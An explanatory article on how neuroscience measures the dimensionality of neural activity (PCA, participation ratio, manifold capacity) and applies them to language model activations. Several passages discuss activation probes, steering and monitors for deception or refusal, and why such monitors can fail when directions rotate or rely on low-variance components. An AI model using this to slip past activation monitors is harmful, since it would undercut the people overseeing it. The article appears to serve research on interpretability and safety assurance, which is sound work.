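# What neuroscience's measures of dimensionality teach about language model activations

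## What does the dimension of neural activity mean?

The dimension of neural activity measures how many independent ways the joint activity of a group of neurons can vary. A recording of a thousand neurons yields a thousand numbers at every moment, but many of those numbers rise and fall together because neurons influence one another and respond to the same events. Far fewer than a thousand numbers may therefore be enough to describe the activity. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have estimated this smaller number in many species and brain areas. They have often disagreed about it, partly because they use the word "dimension" for several different quantities.

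Researchers now use the same measures to study artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A language model also produces thousands of numbers for each piece of text it processes. Some claims about the safety of these models are claims about dimension, such as the claim that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the space of those numbers.

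### Three neurons and four pictures

Suppose an experimenter records three neurons while an animal looks at four pictures, each either bright or dim and tilted either left or right. The average firing rates, in spikes per second, come out like this:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, left | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Bright, right | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Dim, left | 8 | 8 | 6 |
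| Dim, right | 8 | 8 | 4 |

This table is an activation matrix, with one row per stimulus (P rows) and one column per neuron (Q columns). Each row is an activation, the vector of numbers the population produces for one input. In many recordings the rows are successive moments in time instead, but the arithmetic is the same. Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The four points here form a rectangle that spans only two of the three available dimensions, because neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate.

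Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such unused directions when there are too many neurons to plot. It starts by computing the covariance of each pair of neurons, which means subtracting each neuron's mean rate from its column, multiplying the two columns row by row, and averaging the products. The rates of neurons 1 and 2 are always either both 2 above their means or both 2 below, so each neuron has a variance of 4 and their covariance is also 4. Neuron 3 has a variance of 1 and zero covariance with the others. The covariance matrix therefore has the rows (4, 4, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

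The principal components are the perpendicular directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Each component's stretch factor is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the activity along that direction. The first component is neurons 1 and 2 rising together, with eigenvalue 8. The second is neuron 3 alone, with eigenvalue 1. The third is neuron 1 rising while neuron 2 falls, which never happens, so its eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues 8, 1 and 0 make up the spectrum, and their sum, 9, is the total variance of the three neurons.

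Two directions carry all the variance, so the obvious answer is two dimensions. Real recordings are noisy, though, and no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Researchers therefore often count the components that together reach some share of the variance, commonly 80%. In the toy population the first component alone holds 8/9, or 89%. At a threshold of 80% the population has one dimension and at 90% it has two, and the lower count throws away everything the neurons carry about tilt. (The participation ratio, another common summary of the spectrum, needs no threshold.)

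### Ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimension

*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of "dimension". The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons, which doesn't depend on how their activity is structured. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to contain the activity, or a chosen fraction of it, and PCA estimates this number. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify where the activity lies on its surface, which may be flat or curved.

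The last two differ once the surface bends. Suppose three other neurons encode the direction of an animal's head, an angle θ, and their firing rates vary around baseline in proportion to cos θ, sin θ and cos 2θ. As the animal turns through a full circle, the activity traces a closed loop that bends up and down like the rim of a saddle. The three neurons have equal variance and no covariance, so PCA gives three equal eigenvalues, the highest linear dimension that three neurons can have. Yet θ alone determines all three rates, so the intrinsic dimension is one, while the ambient and embedding dimensions are both three.

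*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) points out that a linear method gives an upper limit on the number of intrinsic dimensions, because a surface cannot have more of them than the flat space that contains it. A low count from PCA is therefore evidence that the activity is simple, but a high count doesn't rule that out. The limit holds only if the linear count omits no real variation. In the pictures example, PCA at the 80% threshold gave one dimension for activity that varied with both brightness and tilt.

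### Grid cells: 149, six and two

Rat grid cells are the best-documented real case. A grid cell fires whenever the rat passes through any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor. Cells with the same lattice spacing and orientation form a module. Because the lattice repeats, walking one full period along either of its two axes returns the module to the state it started in. One tile of the lattice therefore covers every state of the module. Opposite edges of the tile represent the same states, and joining them turns the tile into a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

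Theorists had predicted this shape, and Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) found it in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They applied PCA to the firing rates of 149 suitable cells in one module and kept six components. They then reduced the six to three with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and the resulting plot showed a doughnut. Such plots can mislead, so they also counted holes. They grew a ball around every data point at the same rate and recorded which holes lasted over a long range of ball sizes. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this signature, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

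The activity of this module has 149 dimensions, about six, or two, and all three answers are correct. The explanation for the six is the same as in the head-direction example. As a benchmark, Gardner and colleagues built an ideal hexagonal torus from three cosine–sine pairs, which gives six coordinates, all computed from the same two angles.

The figure of six also depends on a choice in the analysis. Gardner and colleagues dropped the components after the sixth because they had no grid structure and the rat's position explained them much less well. They needed this step to demonstrate the torus firmly. Six is the number of linear dimensions that hold the code for position, and accounting for all the variance in the 149 cells would take more.

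The finding of two dimensions is more robust. The torus persisted when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the lattice. It also persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes the same two-dimensional torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, a one-dimensional behaviour. The number of dimensions therefore comes from the circuit and not simply from the task. Some doubt remains about what produces the torus in the data. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making it appear.

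Jazayeri and Ostojic proposed that intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes, here a position on a repeating map. In their view, embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes that information, because it determines what a downstream neuron can extract by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. More linear dimensions let different downstream neurons extract different variables without interference, though too many can hurt generalisation to new situations. They also cautioned that the brain may not use a weighted sum just because an experimenter can always fit one to the data.

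### From low to high

The first reports of low dimension came from small recordings and simple tasks. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, dates an early demonstration to 2003, when Mark Stopfer and colleagues studied the locust's sense of smell. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) lists further examples from prefrontal, motor, visual and hippocampal areas. In these experiments, researchers controlled the behaviour tightly, averaged over many trials, and found that far fewer components than neurons captured most of the variance.

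Gao and Ganguli suspected that neural activity has low dimension in these experiments because the tasks are simple. When a monkey reaches in one of eight directions, the angle of the reach and the time since it began are enough to describe the average state of its arm. If neural activity changes smoothly with both, only a limited number of distinct patterns can appear, no matter how many neurons researchers record.

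The length of a recording also limits the dimension it can show. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, point out that a reach lasts about a second while cortical activity stays correlated with itself for about a tenth of a second, so a recording of one reach contains roughly ten independent samples. Once they allowed for this, simulated networks with random connections had dimensions consistent with those of monkey motor cortex. Low dimension alone is therefore weak evidence that the brain has special wiring to keep its activity simple.

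Richer experiments found higher dimensionality. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded around a thousand neurons in each of two monkeys that pushed on a fixed handle to steer a Pac-Man icon along a path of dots. The monkeys only pushed forward, but the path required different strategies at different moments. The researchers needed more than 75 components to explain 90% of the variance in neural activity, whereas earlier work often estimated 10 to 12 for reaching movements. In *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, Styr, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found high-dimensional activity in motor cortex, with successive wingbeats recruiting different sets of neurons.

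Researchers can agree on the number of dimensions and still disagree about whether it is high or low. Humphries discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex in which 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. The researchers who made the recording interpreted this as high-dimensional. Humphries notes that 128 is also about 1% of the possible maximum, which could just as well be called low.

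In *Dimensionality* (September 2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich argues that much of this dispute is about words. He compares neural activity to a printed page folded into an origami crane. Reading the text takes two dimensions, but describing the wings takes three. Similarly, a population's activity might need 900 of 1,000 components to describe it and still follow a simple curved surface. Perich worries that treating a single notion of dimension as the complete measure of a neural computation, and arguing over whether it is "high" or "low", distracts from the computation itself.

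Different definitions explain the three answers for grid cells, but they don't explain every disagreement. The 10 to 12 components for reaching and the 75 for the Pac-Man task are both linear counts, and they differ because of the task, the number of neurons and the analysis. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) also attribute some of the conflicting reports to unreliable methods for estimating intrinsic dimension. A reported dimension is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition, the method and the experiment behind it.

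### Reading a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token.

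To get one vector per prompt, researchers often take the last-token state, which is the residual stream at the prompt's final token. In a model that generates text from left to right, only the state at that token can depend on the whole prompt, and the model computes the first word of its reply there. Five hundred prompts then give an activation matrix of 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and everything in the three-neuron example applies to it unchanged. Each layer gives its own matrix, so choosing a layer and token is like choosing a brain area and time window in a neural recording.

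Safety researchers care about these matrices because they would like to check a model by more than its words. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, class this kind of work as "assurance", the business of verifying that a system works as intended. Three tools matter most here:

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a property such as deception or harmful intent from activations.
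- Steering changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations or removing one. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a wider programme of this sort, representation engineering, which sets out to locate and edit a model's representations of concepts and took its inspiration from neuroscience.
- Monitoring runs probes while the model is in use and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold.

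All three work best if the property occupies a small part of activation space, so that a few directions capture it, and if that part is stable, so that directions found on one set of prompts still work on the next. Neither condition is guaranteed. In the head-direction example, erasing one direction doesn't erase the variable, even though the variable is a single number. Removing the cos 2θ direction leaves the angle fully readable from the other two neurons, and if the cos θ direction is removed instead, nearly every state still narrows the angle down to two candidates.

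Jazayeri and Ostojic's caution about weighted sums applies less strongly to language models, because the main blocks of a standard model begin by multiplying a rescaled residual stream by a matrix. The next stage of the computation therefore receives weighted sums of the stream's values. A probe can still pick out a direction that later layers ignore.

In other respects, a model is much easier to study than a brain. Even the largest recordings, of up to a million neurons, miss most of a mammalian brain, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can see every unit, though outsiders don't have the weights of the leading companies' closed models. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so experimenters average over trials. They don't need to do this with a model, because the same prompt through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from rounding.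 Gardner and colleagues worked with three rats, each of which needed surgery and weeks of training, while a researcher can run ten thousand new prompts through a model in an afternoon. Researchers can also intervene exactly, by subtracting a chosen direction at a chosen layer, leaving everything else alone and running the prompt again. Gao and Ganguli wrote in 2015 that virtually any experiment one might wish to do on an artificial network was possible, but that a meaningful understanding of such networks was still missing.

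## How is the participation ratio computed, and what does it miss?

The participation ratio reduces a spectrum to a single number. To compute it, add up the eigenvalues and square the sum, then divide by the sum of the squared eigenvalues:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If D eigenvalues equal c and the rest are zero, the numerator is (Dc)² and the denominator is Dc², so the ratio is D. Its minimum is 1, when a single direction carries all the variance. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is between 1 and the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and it usually isn't a whole number. The three neurons that responded to brightness and tilt had eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 0, so their participation ratio is 81/65, or about 1.25.

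The participation ratio is a softer count than the rank of the matrix, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a paper mainly about the bias that small samples introduce. The rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, however small. If a matrix has ten eigenvalues of 1 and gains an eleventh of 0.01, its rank rises from 10 to 11, while its participation ratio rises from 10 to about 10.02.

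You can compute the participation ratio without finding the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the neurons' variances, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries in the covariance matrix. For the three neurons, the matrix entries are four 4s, a 1 and zeros, so their squares again sum to 65.

### From physics to motor cortex

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains that physicists use the reciprocal of the ratio to tell whether a wave spreads across a whole system or stays at a few sites. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) applied the participation ratio to simulated networks of 1,000 randomly connected neurons. With no input, these networks produced chaotic activity that looked like noise, but its participation ratio was about 2% of the number of neurons, even when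 the connections were strong. Abbott and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's own deterministic dynamics produced the fluctuations. When a strong rhythmic input suppressed the chaos, the activity settled into a nearly circular orbit with about two dimensions.

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) computed the participation ratio for recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. It was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other. They chose this measure largely because it is a simple function of the covariance matrix, which let them use Gao and Ganguli's argument about simple tasks and smooth activity to prove an upper limit on the dimension. The limits were 10.5 and 8.6, not far above the measured values.

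Gao and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb for several typical spectra: if the participation ratio is n, the n largest components hold 80% to 90% of the variance. When the eigenvalues decay exponentially, for example, they hold about 86%. The ratio agrees with the older practice of counting components up to a variance threshold only when the spectrum has a suitable shape. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing different criteria for neural dimensionality estimation*, name these two approaches as the most used in neuroscience.

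### One spectrum, four answers

Three other summaries are common. In each, an eigenvalue's share is that eigenvalue divided by the total variance.

- The variance-threshold count is the number of components needed to reach 80% of the variance, as in the three-neuron example.
- The entropy-based rank is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results, reverse the sign and raise e to that power.
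- The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

When D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Two of the three other measures also equal D, while the threshold count is 80% of D.

Now suppose the covariance matrix of 100 neurons has one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 1, for a total variance of 199. Up to an overall scale, this is the spectrum of 100 equally variable neurons in which every pair has a correlation of about 0.5. About half of each neuron's variance comes from a signal they all share, and the rest is unique to that neuron.

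| Summary | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 199² / (100² + 99 × 1²) = 39,601 / 10,099 | 3.9 |
| Entropy-based rank | e^2.98 | 19.7 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 100 + 60 × 1 = 160, just above the 159.2 needed | 61 |

The highest dimensionality here is thirty times the lowest, even with no noise and no missing neurons. The measures differ only in how they treat the ninety-nine small eigenvalues, which together hold half the variance.

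The stable rank depends on the tail only through its sum, so replacing the ninety-nine small eigenvalues with a single eigenvalue of 99 would leave it at 2.0. The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue, so the tail supplies less than 1% of the denominator. Entropy uses logarithms, which give small eigenvalues much more weight, so the tail supplies 88% of it. The threshold count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The first component holds just over 50% of the variance and each later one adds only half a percentage point, so the count is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 61 at 80% and 81 at 90%.

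The rule of thumb fails badly on this spectrum. The participation ratio is 3.9, but the four largest components account for only 52% of the variance.

The participation ratio, the entropy-based rank and the stable rank all come from one formula, which raises each share to a power s, adds up the results, and raises that sum to the power 1/(1 − s). Setting s to 2 gives the participation ratio. The formula approaches the entropy-based rank as s approaches 1, and the stable rank as s grows without limit. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes effective ranks of this kind and notes that a lower s gives small values more weight. The stable rank therefore never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the entropy-based rank.

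Even if everyone uses the same summary, the choice of summary can reverse a comparison between populations. A second population with ten equal eigenvalues has a participation ratio and an entropy-based rank of 10. It has more dimensions than the first population by the participation ratio, which was 3.9 for the first, but fewer by the entropy-based rank, which was 19.7.

*Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank", a term that elsewhere usually means an entropy-based rank proposed by the engineers Roy and Vetterli. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) points out that Roy and Vetterli's version computes shares from the singular values of the data matrix, although one could use their squares instead. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking roots gives the smaller values a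 larger share of the total. On the worked spectrum, Roy and Vetterli's version gives about 88. A paper could therefore correctly report an "effective rank" of 3.9, 19.7 or 88 for these 100 neurons.

### Which mean to subtract

The usual way to centre an activation matrix, as in the three-neuron example, is to subtract from each column that neuron's mean across stimuli. This moves the centre of the cloud of activations to the origin without changing the cloud's shape. Chun and colleagues call the participation ratio of the centred matrix the task dimensionality, and recommend it for questions about how a population encodes a set of stimuli.

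The alternative is to subtract each stimulus's mean across neurons from its row. Chun and colleagues call the resulting participation ratio the neuron dimensionality and recommend it for questions about how neurons covary. The two numbers generally differ. In the three-neuron example, the bright, left-tilted picture produced rates of 12, 12 and 6. Subtracting their mean of 10 leaves 2, 2 and −4. The other three pictures also leave multiples of (1, 1, −2). Brightness and tilt now move the activity along the same line, so the participation ratio drops from 1.25 to 1.

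Not subtracting any mean can distort the result far more. For example, 100 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1 and a mean rate of 1, have a participation ratio of 100. If the analyst forgets to centre the data, the mean adds 1 to every entry of the matrix. One eigenvalue rises to 101, the other ninety-nine stay at 1, and the participation ratio falls to 3.9. The new dominant direction points from the origin to the mean of the data and has nothing to do with how the activity varies.

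*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies dimensionality measures to vectors that summarise pieces of text, to study how varied language models' output is. Its main results use centred vectors. Without centring, the comparisons came out the same way, but the absolute values were smaller because the mean direction dominated the spectrum.

Published formulas don't always show exactly what researchers computed. Abbott and colleagues wrote their matrix without subtracting the means. A follow-up by Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2010), *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics*, includes the subtraction. Both papers report that the leading 10% of components held 90% of the variance, so the earlier paper may have left the subtraction out of only the written formula. Code that follows that formula could still give a much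 lower dimension.

When the stimuli fall into groups, researchers must also choose which mean to subtract. If an activation matrix covers both harmful and harmless prompts, subtracting one overall mean keeps the gap between the two groups' centres as part of the variance, while subtracting each group's own mean removes it. Gao and colleagues made a similar choice when they subtracted the average over all eight reaches, so their figures of 7.1 and 4.6 describe the activity that remained after removing what the reaches had in common.

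### The scale of single units

The participation ratio stays the same when every neuron's activity is multiplied by the same constant, but changes when only one neuron's activity is. If one of the 100 independent neurons from before, now properly centred, is made ten times larger, its variance rises from 1 to 100. The spectrum is then the same as in the worked example, and the participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.9, even though the neurons are as independent as before. This matters for language models because transformers often have a few units with very large activations.

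Neurons in real recordings also differ in variance, though less dramatically. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) calculates how this affects the dimension when neurons are uncorrelated. If all N neurons have equal variance, the dimension is N. Unequal variances make it smaller, though still proportional to N, and it is roughly N/2 when the standard deviation of the variances equals their mean.

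Researchers handle this in several ways. Mazzucato and colleagues excluded neurons whose variance was more than two standard deviations above the population average (8 of 167) when they compared their recordings with shuffled data. Gao and colleagues took the square root of the firing rates, which shrinks the gap between neurons with high and low rates. A more drastic remedy is to divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation. That would restore the value of 100 in the example, but it also gives a unit that barely changes the same weight as one that changes a lot. In a language model, the result describes rescaled activations that later layers never receive. Neither the raw nor the standardised figure is always right, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at individual units.

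### What the spectrum leaves out

A shared signal, a mean that was not subtracted and a single oversized unit have each produced a participation ratio of 3.9. Another summary of the eigenvalues would not separate them, because the three spectra are almost identical. Eigenvalues measure the variance along each direction but not where the direction points. The shared signal's direction involves all 100 neurons equally, while the oversized unit's direction involves only one.

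Rajan and colleagues therefore measured direction separately. They found the plane that held most of the activity in each state of their simulated network, then computed the angles between these planes. When they changed the frequency of the rhythmic input, the activity remained a roughly two-dimensional orbit, but its plane rotated. The participation ratio would have stayed near two at every frequency and not shown the rotation. A probe can fail after such a rotation, even if the dimension stays the same.

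The participation ratio also doesn't detect curvature. The three head-direction neurons have a ratio of 3, although one angle determines all their activity. The reaching task has only two variables, but the surface of average activity bends enough to give a ratio of 7.1 in one monkey. A flat cloud that filled about seven dimensions could give the same ratio.

A component's variance also doesn't show whether anything uses it. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, applies the participation ratio only to the part of one population's activity that predicts activity in another. It gives the example of a channel between two areas that formally has ten dimensions but effectively has close to two, because two of them carry most of the predictive information. This is closer to what a downstream area receives, though two areas can also predict each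 other because a third drives both. For safety, it is more worrying that a model may use a component with little variance. In the worked spectrum, deleting one of the small components would only lower the participation ratio from 3.92 to 3.88, even if a model's later layers relied on that component to determine whether to refuse a request.

Finally, the participation ratio does not measure the number of features, the separate properties of the input that a model represents. A model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition. It works when the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

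For example, a plane can represent five features even though it has only two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the plane's centre, and the arrows are evenly spaced at 72 degrees. When a single feature is active, the activation is its arrow. The readout along that arrow is 1, the readouts along the two neighbouring arrows are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 always identifies the active feature. But when two features that aren't neighbours are active together, their arrows add up to a shorter one that points exactly at the feature between them, and only that inactive feature's readout exceeds the threshold. Such errors are much less likely in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which have room for many more directions that are almost perpendicular.

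If only one of the five features is active at a time and all are equally common, the activations vary equally in both directions of the plane, and the participation ratio is exactly 2. With fifty evenly spaced features, it would still be 2. Likewise, the participation ratio of Llama 3 8B's residual stream cannot exceed 4,096, even if the model stores many times that number of features.

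## What does manifold capacity measure?

Manifold capacity measures how many groups of activations a linear readout can separate per available dimension. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the units' activity and checks whether it exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Unlike the participation ratio, which depends only on how the activations vary, capacity also depends on how they are grouped.

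### Why a probe can fit random labels

The theory starts with isolated points. If each of P points gets one of two labels, there are 2^P possible labellings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of them hyperplanes through the origin can produce in N dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number is twice the number of ways to choose at most N − 1 items from P − 1. For example, three points in a plane have eight labellings. There are three ways to choose at most one item from two (either item, or neither), so lines through the origin can produce six of the eight.

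*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that produces a given labelling of the old points also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. If no such hyperplane passes through the new point, the old labelling gives only one. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double equals the count for the old points in N − 1 dimensions. Two points in a plane have four labellings, two of which double when a third point is added, so the total is again six.

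In N dimensions, a hyperplane can produce every labelling of up to N points and exactly half the labellings of 2N points. When N is large, this fraction falls abruptly around 2N points, so the typical limit is two points per dimension. With 100 dimensions, a random labelling of 150 points is separable more than 99.99% of the time, and a random labelling of 250 points less than 0.1% of the time.

Suppose a researcher collects 400 prompts, half of them harmful, and records the model's last-token state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, for each. Unless some states are duplicates or exact combinations of others, a linear probe can perfectly fit all 2^400 labellings. It would fit coin flips just as well, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the states encode harmfulness. Even with 8,000 prompts, a probe could fit about 98% of random labellings. Only accuracy on prompts outside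 the training set can show that the probe has found a pattern that generalizes.

### From points to manifolds

A dog produces different neural activity at every angle and distance, and a readout for "dog" has to put all of that activity on the same side of its boundary. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) therefore replaces Cover's points with manifolds. A manifold here is the set of activations for one category, such as all the responses to dogs. A coin flip assigns each whole manifold to one of two groups. Capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension at which a hyperplane can still separate the two groups with high probability.

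Two extreme cases bound manifold capacity. If every manifold is a single point, capacity is 2, as Cover found. At the other extreme, each manifold fills an infinite flat space of D dimensions. The weighted sum can then keep the same sign across a manifold only if the weights are perpendicular to all D of its directions. For P manifolds, this requirement uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P equal to 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). If D is 10, a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 95 such manifolds, compared with 2,000 points.

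Real manifolds fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the parts of them that the boundary touches. Chung and colleagues describe those parts with anchor points, which one can find as follows:

1. Place many manifolds in random orientations, label them at random, and find the separating hyperplane with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest activation.
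2. Write the readout's weights as a sum with one term per manifold. Each term is a single point from that manifold (or from the space between its points), multiplied by the manifold's label and by a strength of zero or more. That point is the manifold's anchor point. A manifold far from the boundary has a strength of zero.
3. Change the labels and orientations of all the other manifolds. The boundary now approaches from a different side, so the anchor point moves.
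4. Repeat this many times and collect the anchor points.

When there are many other manifolds in unrelated orientations, together they act on any one manifold as a random vector would. An algorithm can therefore draw random vectors and find the anchor point for each, without simulating the other manifolds. The manifold radius, R, is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension, D, is the average squared length of the random vector's projection onto the direction of the anchor point. For a ball, the random vector and the direction of the anchor point always line up, so D is the ball's ordinary dimension. For a short line segment, the anchor point is always one of the two ends, and D is 1.

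This dimension can be much smaller than the number of linear directions a manifold spans. Chung and colleagues consider an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small relative to its distance from the origin, its manifold dimension is about 14, the same as the participation ratio of points spread evenly over its surface. The two measures can differ greatly for shapes with corners. For example, 200 points, one at each end of 100 perpendicular axes of equal length, have a participation ratio of 100 but a manifold dimension of only about 9, because a hyperplane that approaches from a random side usually meets a single corner first. As either shape grows, the separating hyperplane has to run parallel to more of its directions, and the manifold dimension rises towards 200 for the ellipsoid and 100 for the points. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing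 of Object Manifolds* (2021) notes that intrinsic dimension matters little here, since the readout has to cancel linear directions.

When R√D is well above 1, the three quantities obey a simple approximation:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

The table applies it to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Manifold dimension | Manifold radius | Capacity | Separable manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 82 |
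| 50 | 1 | 0.04 | 164 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 205 |

Halving the dimension doubles the capacity, and halving the radius raises it by a factor of 2.5. For very large manifolds, 1/R² approaches zero and only the dimension matters. For small manifolds, capacity depends mainly on R√D, which *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) calls the manifold's width. Halving the radius of a small manifold therefore offsets quadrupling its dimension.

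Researchers can also measure capacity by brute force, projecting the activations onto random subspaces to find the smallest number of dimensions in which the manifolds usually remain separable. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the result as a measure of how tightly the manifolds can be packed.

### Trained image networks and recorded neurons

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. It measured the manifold that each category's images formed at each layer, using 50 categories at a time. For the 10% of images that scored highest in each category, the manifold dimension in AlexNet fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.

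Putting the rounded figures into the approximation gives a capacity of 0.019 at the start and 0.128 at the end, nearly a sevenfold rise. Most of the rise comes from the change in dimension, which alone would have brought the capacity to 0.076, or 59% of its final value. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the manifolds with balls that had each layer's measured dimension but kept the radius from the input. In the last layers, these balls had 55% of the full capacity.

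Two baselines show that the improvement came from training. An AlexNet with random weights barely improved capacity, and shuffling images between categories removed the improvement across layers. Capacity also depends on sample size, as the shuffled manifolds show. If each manifold consists of M unrelated points, separating the manifolds is as hard as separating all the points, so capacity is 2/M. That gives 0.2 for ten points per manifold and 0.02 for a hundred. Capacity is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples per manifold, and comparisons between layers or models need equal sample sizes or a shuffled baseline.

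The original theory assumed that manifolds have unrelated positions and orientations. In the networks, however, the centres of different categories were correlated, especially in early layers, and randomising the centres raised the capacity. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and the assumption of random labels. Its formula uses the recorded activations and the actual task labels, and it matched brute-force estimates on neural recordings where the earlier theory often didn't. For two manifolds, capacity becomes 2/N*, where N* is the number of neurons, or random dimensions, needed to separate them. The new theory also includes measures of how strongly the manifolds' centres and their axes of variation align.

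In two monkeys that viewed objects from eight categories, Chou and colleagues found that capacity increased from the image pixels to visual area V4, and again to inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of object recognition. It didn't increase when they shuffled the labels. They also reanalysed recordings from mice that were learning to judge whether a stimulus repeated quickly or slowly. Across 22 sessions with one mouse, capacity correlated with the animal's accuracy at 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the fraction of neurons that individually signalled the choice. This is evidence that capacity tracks something relevant to behaviour, although both correlations come from one example animal, and capacity and accuracy could both have improved with practice.

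### Flexibility and generalisation

Another group of neuroscientists applied Cover's idea to experimental conditions instead of whole categories. Their measure, shattering dimensionality, counts how many of the possible two-group splits of the conditions a linear readout can learn. Rigotti and colleagues introduced this kind of count in 2013 with recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, and found that dimensionality fell when the monkeys made errors. In 2020 Bernardi and colleagues used a task with eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. They trained a classifier on each split and averaged the accuracies.

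The four pictures shown to the three neurons that responded to brightness and tilt can be split evenly in three ways: bright against dim, left against right, and a mixed split that puts bright-left and dim-right against the other two. The four activations form a flat rectangle. A linear readout can learn the first two splits but not the mixed one, because each group in the mixed split occupies opposite corners. Adding a fourth neuron that fires above its mean for bright-left and dim-right, and below its mean for the other two, gives the activity a third dimension, and a linear readout can then learn all three splits.

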